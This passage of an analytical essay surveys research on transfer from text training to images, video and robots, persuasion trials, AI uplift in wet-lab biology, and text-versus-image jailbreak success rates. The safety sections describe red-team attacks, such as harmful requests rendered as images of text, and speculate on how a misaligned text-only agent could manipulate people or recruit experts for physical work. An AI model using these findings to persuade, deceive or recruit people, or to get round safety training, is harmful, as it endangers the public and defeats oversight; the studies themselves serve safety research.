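Most other studies start from a finished vision-language model, train it further on text alone, and test it on images. In *X-REASONER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, without any images, to imitate R1's written solutions to 114,000 problems in mathematics, code and science. They then used reinforcement learning on 57,000 text-only mathematics questions.

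Scores on image tests nevertheless rose. On three of the four tests in the table below, the model beat others of similar size that had trained on reasoning with images. MMMU and its harder version, MMMU-Pro, contain university-level questions with pictures, while MathVista and MathVision contain math problems with figures.

| Test | All questions, before | All questions, after | Filtered questions, before | Filtered questions, after |
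|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 53.0% | 56.4% | 39.3% | 41.4% |
| MMMU-Pro | 38.7% | 43.0% | 33.4% | 36.4% |
| MathVista | 62.8% | 69.0% | 57.9% | 60.6% |
| MathVision | 25.0% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 21.8% |

A model can answer some of these questions without the picture, so text training might raise its score without improving its use of images. To account for this, Liu and colleagues hid the pictures, had the original and the trained model answer each question three times, and excluded questions that a model consistently got right. This removed about a third of MMMU. The filtered columns show results for the remaining questions, where the gains were smaller, at 2 to 3 points.

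The filter is a good check, but it misses some questions that a model can guess from their wording. A model that guesses such a question correctly 60% of the time will get it right three times in a row only 22% of the time, so most questions like this stay in. Some of the remaining gain may come from better guessing, and the real improvement in reasoning about pictures could be smaller than the gain in the table.

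The subject of the training text also mattered. In a separate comparison, reinforcement learning on written mathematics raised the score on MathVision from 24.7% to 28.1% and the score on a test of medical images from 57.4% to 58.4%. Training on written medical questions raised the medical image score to 59.2% but MathVision only to 26.2%, and it did not improve scores on text-only school mathematics. Training on mathematics seems to teach more widely useful skills, but not to replace medical knowledge.

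Bousselham, Kuehne and Schmid (2025), in *VOLD*, used a text-only model, Qwen3-8B, as the teacher for a vision-language model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The student first learned to imitate the teacher's written solutions. It then wrote its own solutions to mathematical problems and received a reward for each correct answer. When an answer was wrong, the teacher also assigned a probability to each token of the student's solution, and training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

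The student's score rose from 27.1% to 32.0% on MMMU-Pro and from 21.9% to 28.0% on MathVision. On MMStar, another test with pictures, the overall score hardly changed, but the reasoning score rose from 53.5% to 55.9% while the perception score fell from 58.4% to 54.4%.

Training never altered the vision encoder, so it still passed on the same information about each picture. The language model must have become worse at using that information, possibly because a model that writes long solutions relies more on its own earlier sentences and less on the picture. Bousselham and colleagues attribute the trade-off between perception and reasoning to reasoning training in general, rather than to the lack of images, because another model built from the same base but trained on reasoning with images had a similar loss. That model scored 53.2% on perception and 58.6% on reasoning.

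Training on image problems still helped after the text training. Text training alone had raised the student's MathVista score only from 61.2% to 61.9%. When Bousselham and colleagues continued reinforcement learning with image problems, the score rose to 63.4%.

### Near-perfect text skills that failed on pictures

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, got a much less encouraging result from simpler problems. One task is to find which shape on a grid is closest to a given shape, and the other is to add up the areas of several shapes. Each task exists as both a written description and a picture, so performance on the two forms can be compared directly. The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on 4,000 written examples of each task and tested them on both forms.

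After training to imitate worked solutions, the models solved over 99% of the written grid problems. When the grids were shown as pictures, the smaller model solved 4.8% and the larger one 4.2%. On problems about the areas of shapes in pictures, they solved 13% and 16%. Reinforcement learning on the written problems helped a little, raising the larger model's score on areas to 28%, but neither model solved more than about 6% of the picture grids.

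The models in *X-REASONER* and *VOLD* came from the same family, so the difference needs an explanation. Suppose a model must first read a picture correctly and then reason correctly from what it has read. Its chance of success is roughly

P(success) = P(reads correctly) × P(reasons correctly, having read correctly).

Text training gave a moderate boost on tests where the model could already read much of what it saw, and almost none where it couldn't. Invented figures illustrate how reading accuracy could produce this pattern. If a model reads a grid correctly 5% of the time, even flawless reasoning can't raise its score above 5%. If it reads a graph correctly 70% of the time, improving its reasoning accuracy from 60% to 70% raises its score from 42% to 49%.

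Two further results from Li and colleagues support this account. Training on worked solutions to the picture grids brought the larger model to roughly 90%, so the encoder provides the information the task needs. After reinforcement learning on pictures, the smaller model reached 64.4% if it had first trained on the written version and 49.6% if it hadn't. The skill learned from text was therefore useful once the model had also learned to read the grids. Making a model describe the picture before reasoning about it, and rewarding accurate descriptions, also helped.

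The amount and variety of text may also have mattered. Li and colleagues used 8,000 examples of two narrow tasks, whereas Liu and colleagues used well over 100,000 varied problems. Narrow imitation can damage skills even within text. When Li and colleagues combined both tasks in a written question, untrained models answered correctly almost half the time, but models that had imitated solutions to each task separately did so no more than 2.2% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the same separate tasks raised the combined score to 93% for the smaller model and 81% for the larger. With pictures throughout, the scores were 17% and 31%.

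### Video, sound and the use of tools

In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) first separated two kinds of failure in models that process video and sound: failing to notice facts and failing to combine them. Nine models answered about 4,000 simple questions about videos and averaged 94.7% accuracy. The researchers kept the questions that all nine got right and wrote new ones that required two or three of the same facts. For example, one simple question might ask which song was playing and another who sat down, while the combined question would ask who sat down during that song. Accuracy fell to 64.1% with two facts and 62.3% with three. The models often failed even though they could perceive the facts they needed, and training in reasoning should help most with such failures.

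Cheng and colleagues also measured whether the two abilities can improve independently. Training moves a model's parameters along a gradient, the direction that changes the loss fastest. Call the gradient for the reasoning questions g_R and the one for the perception questions g_P. Removing the part of g_R that lies along g_P leaves

r = g_R − (g_P · g_R / ‖g_P‖²) g_P.

A very small step along r should leave the perception loss on the training questions unchanged. On new questions, a step along r lowered the reasoning loss by 6.0% and the perception loss by 0.06%, while an ordinary step of the same size lowered them by 7.4% and 2.1%. So most of the improvement in reasoning was possible with little change in perception. However, this was a single step in a 3-billion-parameter model, and thousands of steps might still change perception.

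The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Omni, either on text or on video with sound. The reasoning column averages nine of the model's scores, and the perception column averages five.

| Further training | Reasoning | Perception | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 77.4 | – |
| Video and sound | 47.4 | 79.1 | 655 |
| Text | 49.4 | 76.4 | 284 |
| Text, then a little video and sound | 48.5 | 78.5 | 367 |

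Text training produced the best reasoning in less than half the computing time, but perception fell slightly. A small amount of video training repaired that loss but lowered reasoning by about one point. Training on video and sound improved both reasoning and perception. Perception fell only when the training left out video and sound, so Bousselham and colleagues' explanation is hard to accept as a general rule. The two studies used different models, data and tests, and theirs had only one image-trained model for comparison.

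The text that worked best consisted of scripts from a video dataset, which described what the camera showed, what people said and what other sounds occurred, together with questions about the scripts. This is close to Chalmers's condition that developers write out in words what a multimodal model would learn from images. More ordinary text, consisting of general reasoning examples followed by reinforcement learning on general and mathematical questions, led to a lower average of 44.6, so about half of the gain remained when the text had nothing to do with video.

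Most of the benefit didn't require any filming, though. Cheng and colleagues had a text-only language model write scripts about fictional scenes, with questions and worked answers, and training on these brought the average to 47.5. The text-only model had evidently learned enough about how sights and sounds occur together to write useful exercises for a model that can see and hear. Its instructions included statistics about the types of question in existing datasets, so it had some help in choosing what the exercises should cover.

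The results also varied with the model. The same method added only 3.2 points to the smallest Gemma 4 model in the study, and two of its nine scores fell.

Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the dispute about agents. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni on written records of agents at work, using 16,000 examples for imitation and 8,000 for reinforcement learning. They tested it on OmniGAIA, which requires a model to use tools over many turns while combining evidence from images, video and sound. Its success rate rose from 3.6% to 13.1%, almost matching the 13.3% that another team's version of the model reached after training on several kinds of data.

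| Difficulty | Before | After text training | After training on several kinds of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.2% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| Medium | 1.3% | 15.0% | 11.3% |
| Hard | 1.3% | 6.4% | 3.9% |

The text-trained model did better on the medium and hard tasks and much worse on the easy ones. Harder tasks may depend more on planning a long series of steps, which written records can teach. But both versions failed about 87% of the time overall, so a handful of tasks could account for much of the difference. The two versions also differed in their training examples and methods, so the near tie doesn't establish that text is as good as video for this purpose. The result does show that practice with tools in text can carry over to tasks that involve other kinds of data.

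### What a language-trained base adds to a robot

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction and produces a robot's movements. Developers usually build one from a vision-language model. Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (2023) made the approach well known by writing each movement of a robot arm as a short string of tokens, so that a network trained to answer questions about pictures could also control the arm. In tests, a version trained on robot data starting from random parameters did very poorly. Mixing web images and text into the robot training helped the robot deal with unfamiliar objects and surroundings.

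That comparison shows that the base helped, but it can't separate the effect of text from that of images, because the base had learned from both. Google's *PaLM-E* (2023) comes closer to doing so. Its developers attached encoders for camera images and other sensor readings to PaLM, a language model. In one version, they kept PaLM's parameters fixed and trained only the parts that converted the readings into its input. This version could still plan for robots, though it struggled with some tasks. The plans were text, and separate controllers moved the robot, so PaLM's knowledge of language helped in deciding what to do but not in controlling the movements.

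A more recent comparison, *VLM4VLA* (2026), converts a range of vision-language models into robot controllers by the same simple method. These controllers consistently outperformed ones trained from scratch. But a model's general ability poorly predicted how well it controlled a robot, and its visual part limited performance more than its language part did. If that holds widely, a better language model won't by itself make a much better robot controller.

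To measure the contribution of text, researchers would need at least four versions of one controller, in which the language part and the vision encoder each start either pretrained or random. Suppose the robot succeeds 10% of the time with neither pretrained, 15% with only the language part, 40% with only the encoder, and 60% with both. Pretraining on language then adds 5 points when the encoder starts random and 20 points when it starts pretrained. Comparing only the first and last versions would show a gain of 50 points, but not how much of it came from text.

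The choice of tasks would matter too. If the only object on the table is a cup and the only instruction is to pick it up, a controller can ignore the words, and training on language adds almost nothing. An instruction such as "put away whatever would spoil overnight" requires knowledge that is common in text but absent from camera images. Even with that knowledge, a robot might identify the milk correctly and still drop it. The GPT-6 Astra trials had a similar split between placing objects and inserting a plug, although Astra's training included images.

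### What the starting models had already learned

The same problem affects most of the image and video studies. Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen2.5-Omni had already learned to connect pictures with words before researchers trained them on extra reasoning text. The experiments therefore show that text can improve the reasoning of a model that can already process images, but not that a model trained only on text would reason equally well about pictures as soon as someone attached an image encoder.

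Training on text may also have made existing skills more reliable instead of adding new ones, as Yue and colleagues argued reinforcement learning does within text. Liu and colleagues found that their model also solved more image problems than the original when each had five attempts. That is some evidence of a wider range of solutions, but Yue and colleagues' test requires more than five attempts to settle the question.

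Transfer in the other direction complicates things further. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, investigated whether training on images changes how a model handles problems that contain no images. They recorded a multimodal model's activations for text and for pictures, averaged each set, and took the direction from one average to the other. If v is that direction, with length 1, and h is the model's activations at some point in a text problem, they replaced h with

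h − α(h · v)v.

With α = 1, this removes everything that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model doesn't use that direction for text problems, its answers to them should hardly change.

In Chameleon-7B, a model from Meta that handles text and images, removing the direction at one layer lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on written problems about following directions through space and raised it by 5.6 points on problems with logical expressions. None of the 101 random directions that Zhang and colleagues removed had a comparable effect. They found related patterns in nine of the ten model set-ups they tested, and an adjusted method produced one in the tenth. Problems about mental rotation and paper folding were also affected. The researchers claim only that the models use representations which training on images introduced or strengthened, not that they form anything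 like a picture.

Whether image training introduced the structure or strengthened what text had already produced depended on the model. Removing the direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model with a similar design to Chameleon's, made almost no difference, and Zhang and colleagues infer that image training introduced the structure in Chameleon. But Meta trained Chameleon from scratch, and a direction that is meaningful in one network may not be meaningful in another trained separately. The Qwen comparison is more informative because Qwen's multimodal models were built from its text models. The text-only versions already had a similar dependence, and training on images made it stronger. So text alone can produce some of the structure that a model uses to reason about space.

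So a multimodal model's success on written spatial problems is poor evidence about text training, even when the test contains no pictures. Some of what Qwen2.5-VL gained from extra text may also have depended on structure it had learned from images, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test that.

Han and colleagues' models avoid the difficulty because they were trained only on text before the image training began. Their larger models needed 2.5 million captioned pictures and 7 million further examples to become usable with images, a small addition to a trillion tokens of text. The better of the two then averaged 38.6% on the image tests. Someone with a text-only model can therefore adapt it to images without starting again, but extensive training on text doesn't by itself make it good at interpreting them. Han and colleagues tested only still images, so we don't know how much further training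 the same model would need to follow a video or steer a robot arm.

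## Trials of what text can bring about through people

Until someone connects a text-trained model to a robot, most of its effects on the physical world depend on what people do after reading its output. Individual cases are a poor guide to the size of those effects. The man in the Miami case may have gone to the storage unit because of Gemini's messages, but nobody can observe what he would have done without them, and lawsuits over harm from chatbots generally have the same difficulty. Randomised trials avoid this problem by using chance to decide who talks with the AI. The groups should then differ on average only in that, so a difference in outcomes too large to be luck is an effect of the conversation.

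### AI against practised persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four trials in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. In three of the trials, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after a text chat with an AI or a human who argued for it. A control group instead chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

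Most of the human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had held a median of roughly 10,000 conversations over their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead |
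|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 laypeople | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI shifted opinion by about 13 points on average. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the different groups of humans.

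Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points, and their improvement could have been due to chance. Debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

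The likely reason is that the AI could fit in fewer factual claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But the slowed AI also wrote less and replied later, so the trial can't separate the effect of the claims from those of length and speed.

The human debaters typed about 34 words a minute, while people speak at about 150, so the text format probably held them back. It may also have helped the AI, which can put on a screen at once what would take it about two minutes to say aloud. Being limited to text may therefore be little handicap for an AI trying to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research on political messages in which video persuaded only slightly better than text, but nobody in their own trials spoke or appeared on camera.

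The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can read images, although they exchanged only text with participants. The trials are evidence about text as a channel, not about models trained only on text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger set of trials, tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults. One was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a small text-only model. It shifted opinion by about 6 points after ordinary training for conversation, and by about 9 when a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies. That made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. So persuading people doesn't seem to require training on images, or even a leading model.

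### From opinions to actions

The fourth of the expert trials used real money, because changing a survey answer costs participants nothing. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Beforehand, 1,528 of them had been randomly assigned to talk with Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 to talk with one of 18 professional canvassers, and 341 to have a neutral conversation. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

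People who talked with the AI gave an average of 21p more than the control group, and people who talked with a canvasser gave about 7p more. The AI got more people to donate and got larger donations from those who gave. It was instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves, a strategy that had done well in earlier research, while the professional canvassers were working in an unfamiliar medium. Even so, the difference is large for a decision about at most £1.

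*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials with 14,779 UK adults, in which AI models tried to get people to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and completed the form. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one trial and 19.7 in the other.

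The petition trials also suggest that changes in opinion are a poor guide to whether people will act. The versions of the AI that changed people's views most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Of eight strategies, supplying facts was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already sympathised with the cause. An agent that needs somebody to act may therefore do better to look for people who partly agree with it than to convert opponents.

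### False claims and fading effects

If the number of claims drives changes of opinion, an AI can become more persuasive by making more claims than it can get right. In the *Levers* trials, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims using a model that could search the web, and compared a sample of the results with the judgements of professional fact-checkers. Most claims were accurate, but when they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. With the combination of model, training and instructions they estimated to be most persuasive, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

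False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Readers also gave little sign of noticing falsehoods. In the later expert trials, the share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the partner had made things up.

Warning people may not help much either. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared different instructions in experiments where an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 9.1 points among people who knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which was not detectably less than in the standard version. Only taking away the AI's facts and counterarguments made a clear difference. The AI was arguing against false beliefs, and a warning might work better when an AI argues for them.

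The effects fade considerably. In the *Levers* trials, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion that GPT-4o produced remained a month later. In the expert trials, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The humans' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which may not differ from zero. About four and a half months after the donation trial, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

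An effect that lost 60% of its size every month would be practically gone after ten months. The two sets of trials used different models and topics, but together they suggest that effects shrink quickly at first and that a small remainder lasts longer. However, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in people's judgements of wrongdoing that lasted at least two weeks and, if anything, grew.

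### What one paid conversation can't show

These trials were randomised, so their results are solid evidence that, in these settings, the conversations caused the changes. Applying them to a misaligned agent, one pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, takes several further steps.

The researchers told the models to persuade, so the trials measured ability and not whether a model would try unprompted. Participants had signed up for a paid study and gave the AI their attention, which a stranger online might not get. The stakes were low. Nearly all the results concern a single conversation, whereas a determined agent could come back every day, choose when to approach someone, offer favours and lie about what it was. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) is closer to that case because it studied manipulative conversations, with 1,035 people, but it measured their beliefs only straight afterwards.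 *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data on 770 Italian adults who talked with an AI in four waves, which should let researchers study whether repetition makes people yield a little more each time or become suspicious, since either might happen.

Averages are also the wrong measure for some kinds of harm. Suppose one person in 10,000 would do something drastic if an AI urged them to. A trial with 6,923 participants would have about a 50% chance of including no such person, but a system that talked with a million people would encounter about 100. No ethical trial would ask participants to do the drastic thing either. The trials show that text can influence many people slightly, which is relevant to elections and fundraising, but they give almost no information about how often it has a large effect on someone.

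### Whether text can supply hands-on skill

A text-only agent that needed difficult physical work done would have to get a person to attempt it, and that person would have to be able to do it. Researchers have studied this most carefully in laboratory biology, because of the worry that AI could help untrained people make something dangerous.

Written tests had suggested that the help might be considerable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to models answered on-screen biology questions about four times as accurately as those without. But a novice can copy a model's correct answer to a written question, whereas they would have to carry out a physical procedure themselves.

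*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of practical work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI tools, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

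The main measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models managed it (5.2%) and five without (6.6%).

There were too few successes to tell whether the models helped. Two more in the model group would have put it ahead. Its success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting a novice's chances of success by about three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

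The trial was too small because the work proved harder than Hong and colleagues expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a person with AI help would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a person without it, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the chance of any benefit at about 85%. People with AI access were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, but the steps are not independent evidence, because the same people appear at every step and nobody reaches a late step without passing the earlier ones. A modest benefit seems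 the best guess, though AI help might also make no difference or double the chance of success.

The intervals do make a very large effect from these models unlikely. For comparison, forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat found a fivefold effect.

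In the trial, 60% of the people with models uploaded images, so it didn't test text alone. Both groups could also watch videos, and both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This fits the view that skilled movement is hard to put into words. But more media didn't always mean better help. While preparing the pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio. The volunteers found it distracting and mostly relied on written instructions instead. They also kept getting instructions from the model to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. In the pilot itself, four of five people with a text-based model completed the work within two attempts, compared with three of five without it,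 a difference too small to settle anything.

### Bad advice or the limits of words

People who expect text to remain a poor way to teach usually point to tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of Hong and colleagues' records, suggests that a lack of this knowledge was only part of the problem. The original analysis counted 56 people with access to models as passing a planning step that could be done entirely on a computer. Their notebooks showed that only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those finished the task. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

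Many of the bad plans followed wrong advice from the models. People who got the plan right may also have been more careful in the lab, so correct advice wouldn't necessarily have brought everyone else up to 41%. Still, wrong advice is a separate problem from the limits of text, and better models can fix it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly written questions better. The UK's AI Security Institute is more confident, and says its internal studies found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. A larger trial with current models would still have to measure how many more novices succeed with a model than without one.

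So far, text has measurably changed what people believe, sign and give, but in the one sizeable trial of practical work it gave people little or no skill. The results aren't directly comparable, because giving away part of a £1 bonus takes a moment and the laboratory work took weeks. But they suggest that a text-only agent would find it easier to recruit someone who already has a skill than to teach someone who doesn't. If one person in ten would agree to help, and a novice succeeds 5% of the time while an expert succeeds 90% of the time, asking an expert is 18 times as likely to work as asking a novice. Experts might refuse more often, since they are better placed to recognise what they are being asked to do, and this would shrink the advantage. It would disappear if only one expert in 180 agreed while one novice in ten still did.

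## Safety comparisons between text and image inputs

Users and strangers can influence an AI because they control much of its input. An agent that accepts images might be easier to lead into doing harm than one that accepts only text. Researchers have tested this by giving models harmful or risky requests in both forms.

There are two main reasons to expect images to increase the risk. First, they give outsiders another way to influence an agent. Someone who can't change the agent's instructions may still be able to put a picture where the agent will open it. Second, developers do much of their safety training with written requests, so a model that has learned to refuse a request in writing may not refuse the same request in a picture.

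Images could also reduce the risk by showing the model more of the situation. In one of the everyday examples collected in *When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks how to get to a street, and the photograph shows that the road is badly flooded. A model that received only the question would have no reason to warn the user.

### What a matched comparison can measure

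A matched comparison gives a model the same request as text and with an image, then counts how often each version leads to misbehaviour. The usual measure is

attack success rate = successful attempts / all attempts.

Some studies count an attack as successful if it produces a harmful answer in a chat, and others if it makes an agent issue an unauthorised command. Success rates also depend on how hard the attackers tried. It is therefore reasonable to compare rates within a study, but rarely between studies.

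The main weakness of these comparisons is that an image rarely carries exactly the same information as its description. In another of Lou and colleagues' examples, a user shows the gear for a 60-kilometre bicycle ride, dangerously without a helmet, and asks for suggestions. A description that lists the gear might not mention the missing helmet, which makes the text version harder, but mentioning it makes the text version easier because the model no longer has to notice that the helmet is missing.

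Researchers can match the content of text and image inputs exactly by using a picture of the words. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) did this in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* and found that harmful requests succeeded 7 percentage points more often on average as images than as ordinary text. Because the wording was identical, this supports the concern about safety training. But the finding applies only to pictures of text, and results for photographs could be different.

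Lee and colleagues also tested whether 13 models would answer according to a passage that contradicted what they had learned in training. On each of two sets of questions, nine of the models followed the passage more often when it was an image. Most of the differences were small, but on one set Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the image 2.5 times as often as the text. The preference was much less stable when the models received a text and an image that contradicted each other. Reversing their order changed which form 8 of the 13 models favoured on one set of questions, and 6 on the other.

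All the models in these studies can process images, so the text results show how multimodal models handle written requests. A text-only model may handle them differently. Even when image attacks succeed less often than text attacks, the results don't show that accepting images makes a model safer. If a request works 30% of the time as text and 9% of the time with an image, an attacker who can choose will send the text, so the model is still exposed to the 30% rate. The subset argument therefore applies to inputs as well as actions. Against a deliberate attacker, accepting images can help only if it changes how the model handles text, for instance through training. It can more easily help a well-meaning user who needs a warning.

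### How to read a table of attack success rates

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, compared two generations of models from four developers. Twenty-six red teamers, people who try to make AI systems misbehave, wrote 363 pairs of requests about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Each pair had a text version and a version with an image. Annotators rated how harmful the answers were without knowing which model had produced them or whether the request had included an image.

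| Model | With image | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Pixtral Large | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Qwen Omni | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| All eight | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The first row means that roughly 33 of the 363 image requests succeeded against GPT-4o, compared with roughly 109 of the text requests. Against its successor, GPT-5, about 98 image requests and 94 text requests succeeded. GPT-5 was therefore slightly safer than GPT-4o with text and much less safe with images.

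The bottom row suggests that text is slightly more dangerous overall, but the difference varies widely by model. Attacks using text succeeded more often than those using images by 21 points against GPT-4o, but less often by 16 points against Qwen VL Plus. The eight differences average about 3 points in favour of text, with a standard error of about 4, so a different selection of models could easily reverse the result. The choice of model mattered much more than the form of the request, with success rates for images ranging from 0.05 to 0.61.

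The paper's table and its discussion of the results give different rates for some of the older models. For example, the discussion gives GPT-4o rates of 0.067 with images and 0.043 with text. The table is probably more reliable, because it matches the changes between generations that Ford and colleagues report.

In 211 of the 363 image requests, the picture was harmless and the text was harmful, so those requests mostly test whether adding a harmless picture changes a model's response to a harmful request. Only 63 combined a harmful picture with harmless text. The small overall difference is therefore weak evidence about how models respond to harm that appears only in the picture.

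Refusals also complicate the comparison because they receive the lowest harm rating, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly despite being useless. Ford and colleagues attribute the low attack success rates of the Claude models largely to frequent refusals. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, and attacks against them succeeded more often overall.

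### Whether the danger is in the words or the picture

In *Lingua-SafetyBench*, Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models from seven families on 100,440 image-text pairs in ten languages. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time when the text stated the danger and 32% when the danger was mainly in the image. The two groups contained different requests, and both included images, so this isn't a matched comparison of text and image inputs.

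The second group allows a closer comparison, because it presented its material in three ways. Attacks succeeded 21% of the time with a picture alone, 35% with an image of written words, and 40% with both. The most likely explanation for the lower rate with pictures alone is that models often can't tell what such pictures are meant to convey. They give a harmless answer because they misunderstood, which may look like good safety training.

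The results by language fit this explanation. Attacks worked slightly more often in English and Chinese than in the other eight languages when the danger was in the image (34% versus 32%), but less often when it was in the text (44% versus 48%). Shi and colleagues suggest that models have had more safety training in English and Chinese but also understand images better in those languages. They expect some risks now hidden by poor understanding to emerge as models improve.

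Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMT*, replaced the pictures in an existing set of image requests with detailed descriptions written by another model. Every open model they tested except Llama-3.2-90B-Vision gave safe answers more often with the descriptions. A description puts the danger into words, which is the form safety training is most likely to have prepared the model for.

Lou and colleagues got different results with everyday hazards. Their test, SaLAD, pairs 2,013 real photographs with questions designed not to reveal the danger on their own. A model passes an unsafe case only if it identifies and explains the risk, so a refusal without an explanation fails. The best of the 18 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 57.2% of the unsafe cases, and the average was about 31%.

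They then gave three models about 200 of the unsafe cases with the photograph, with a description instead, or with only the question. The table shows the share of cases in which the model gave a proper warning, so higher numbers are better.

| Model | Photograph | Description | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 32.0% | 36.5% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.0% | 27.5% | 23.5% |
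| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 28.5% | 18.5% | 22.0% |

Two of the models did worse with a description than with the photograph, and the third did slightly better. Lou and colleagues explain that the risk is often in a fine detail that the description omits. The samples are small, so a difference of 4.5 points is only nine cases. But all three models gave more warnings with the photograph than with the question alone, so seeing the situation made them somewhat safer.

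The models mostly had the necessary knowledge, since they answered over 80% of questions correctly when Lou and colleagues tested them on the same risks in written multiple-choice form. For example, they could identify cycling without a helmet as dangerous, but they often failed to detect that the helmet was missing, or detected it and didn't mention it.

These studies are easier to reconcile when sorted by type of danger. If a description can state the danger fully, putting it into words tends to help the model refuse. The model is safer with the picture if the danger is a small detail that a description would miss. When a harmful request appears only in the picture, a model that reads images poorly may be safe simply because it doesn't understand the request.

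### How the age of the model matters

A model has to understand a harmful request before it can carry it out, just as it has to read a diagram before it can reason about it. The attack success rate is therefore roughly

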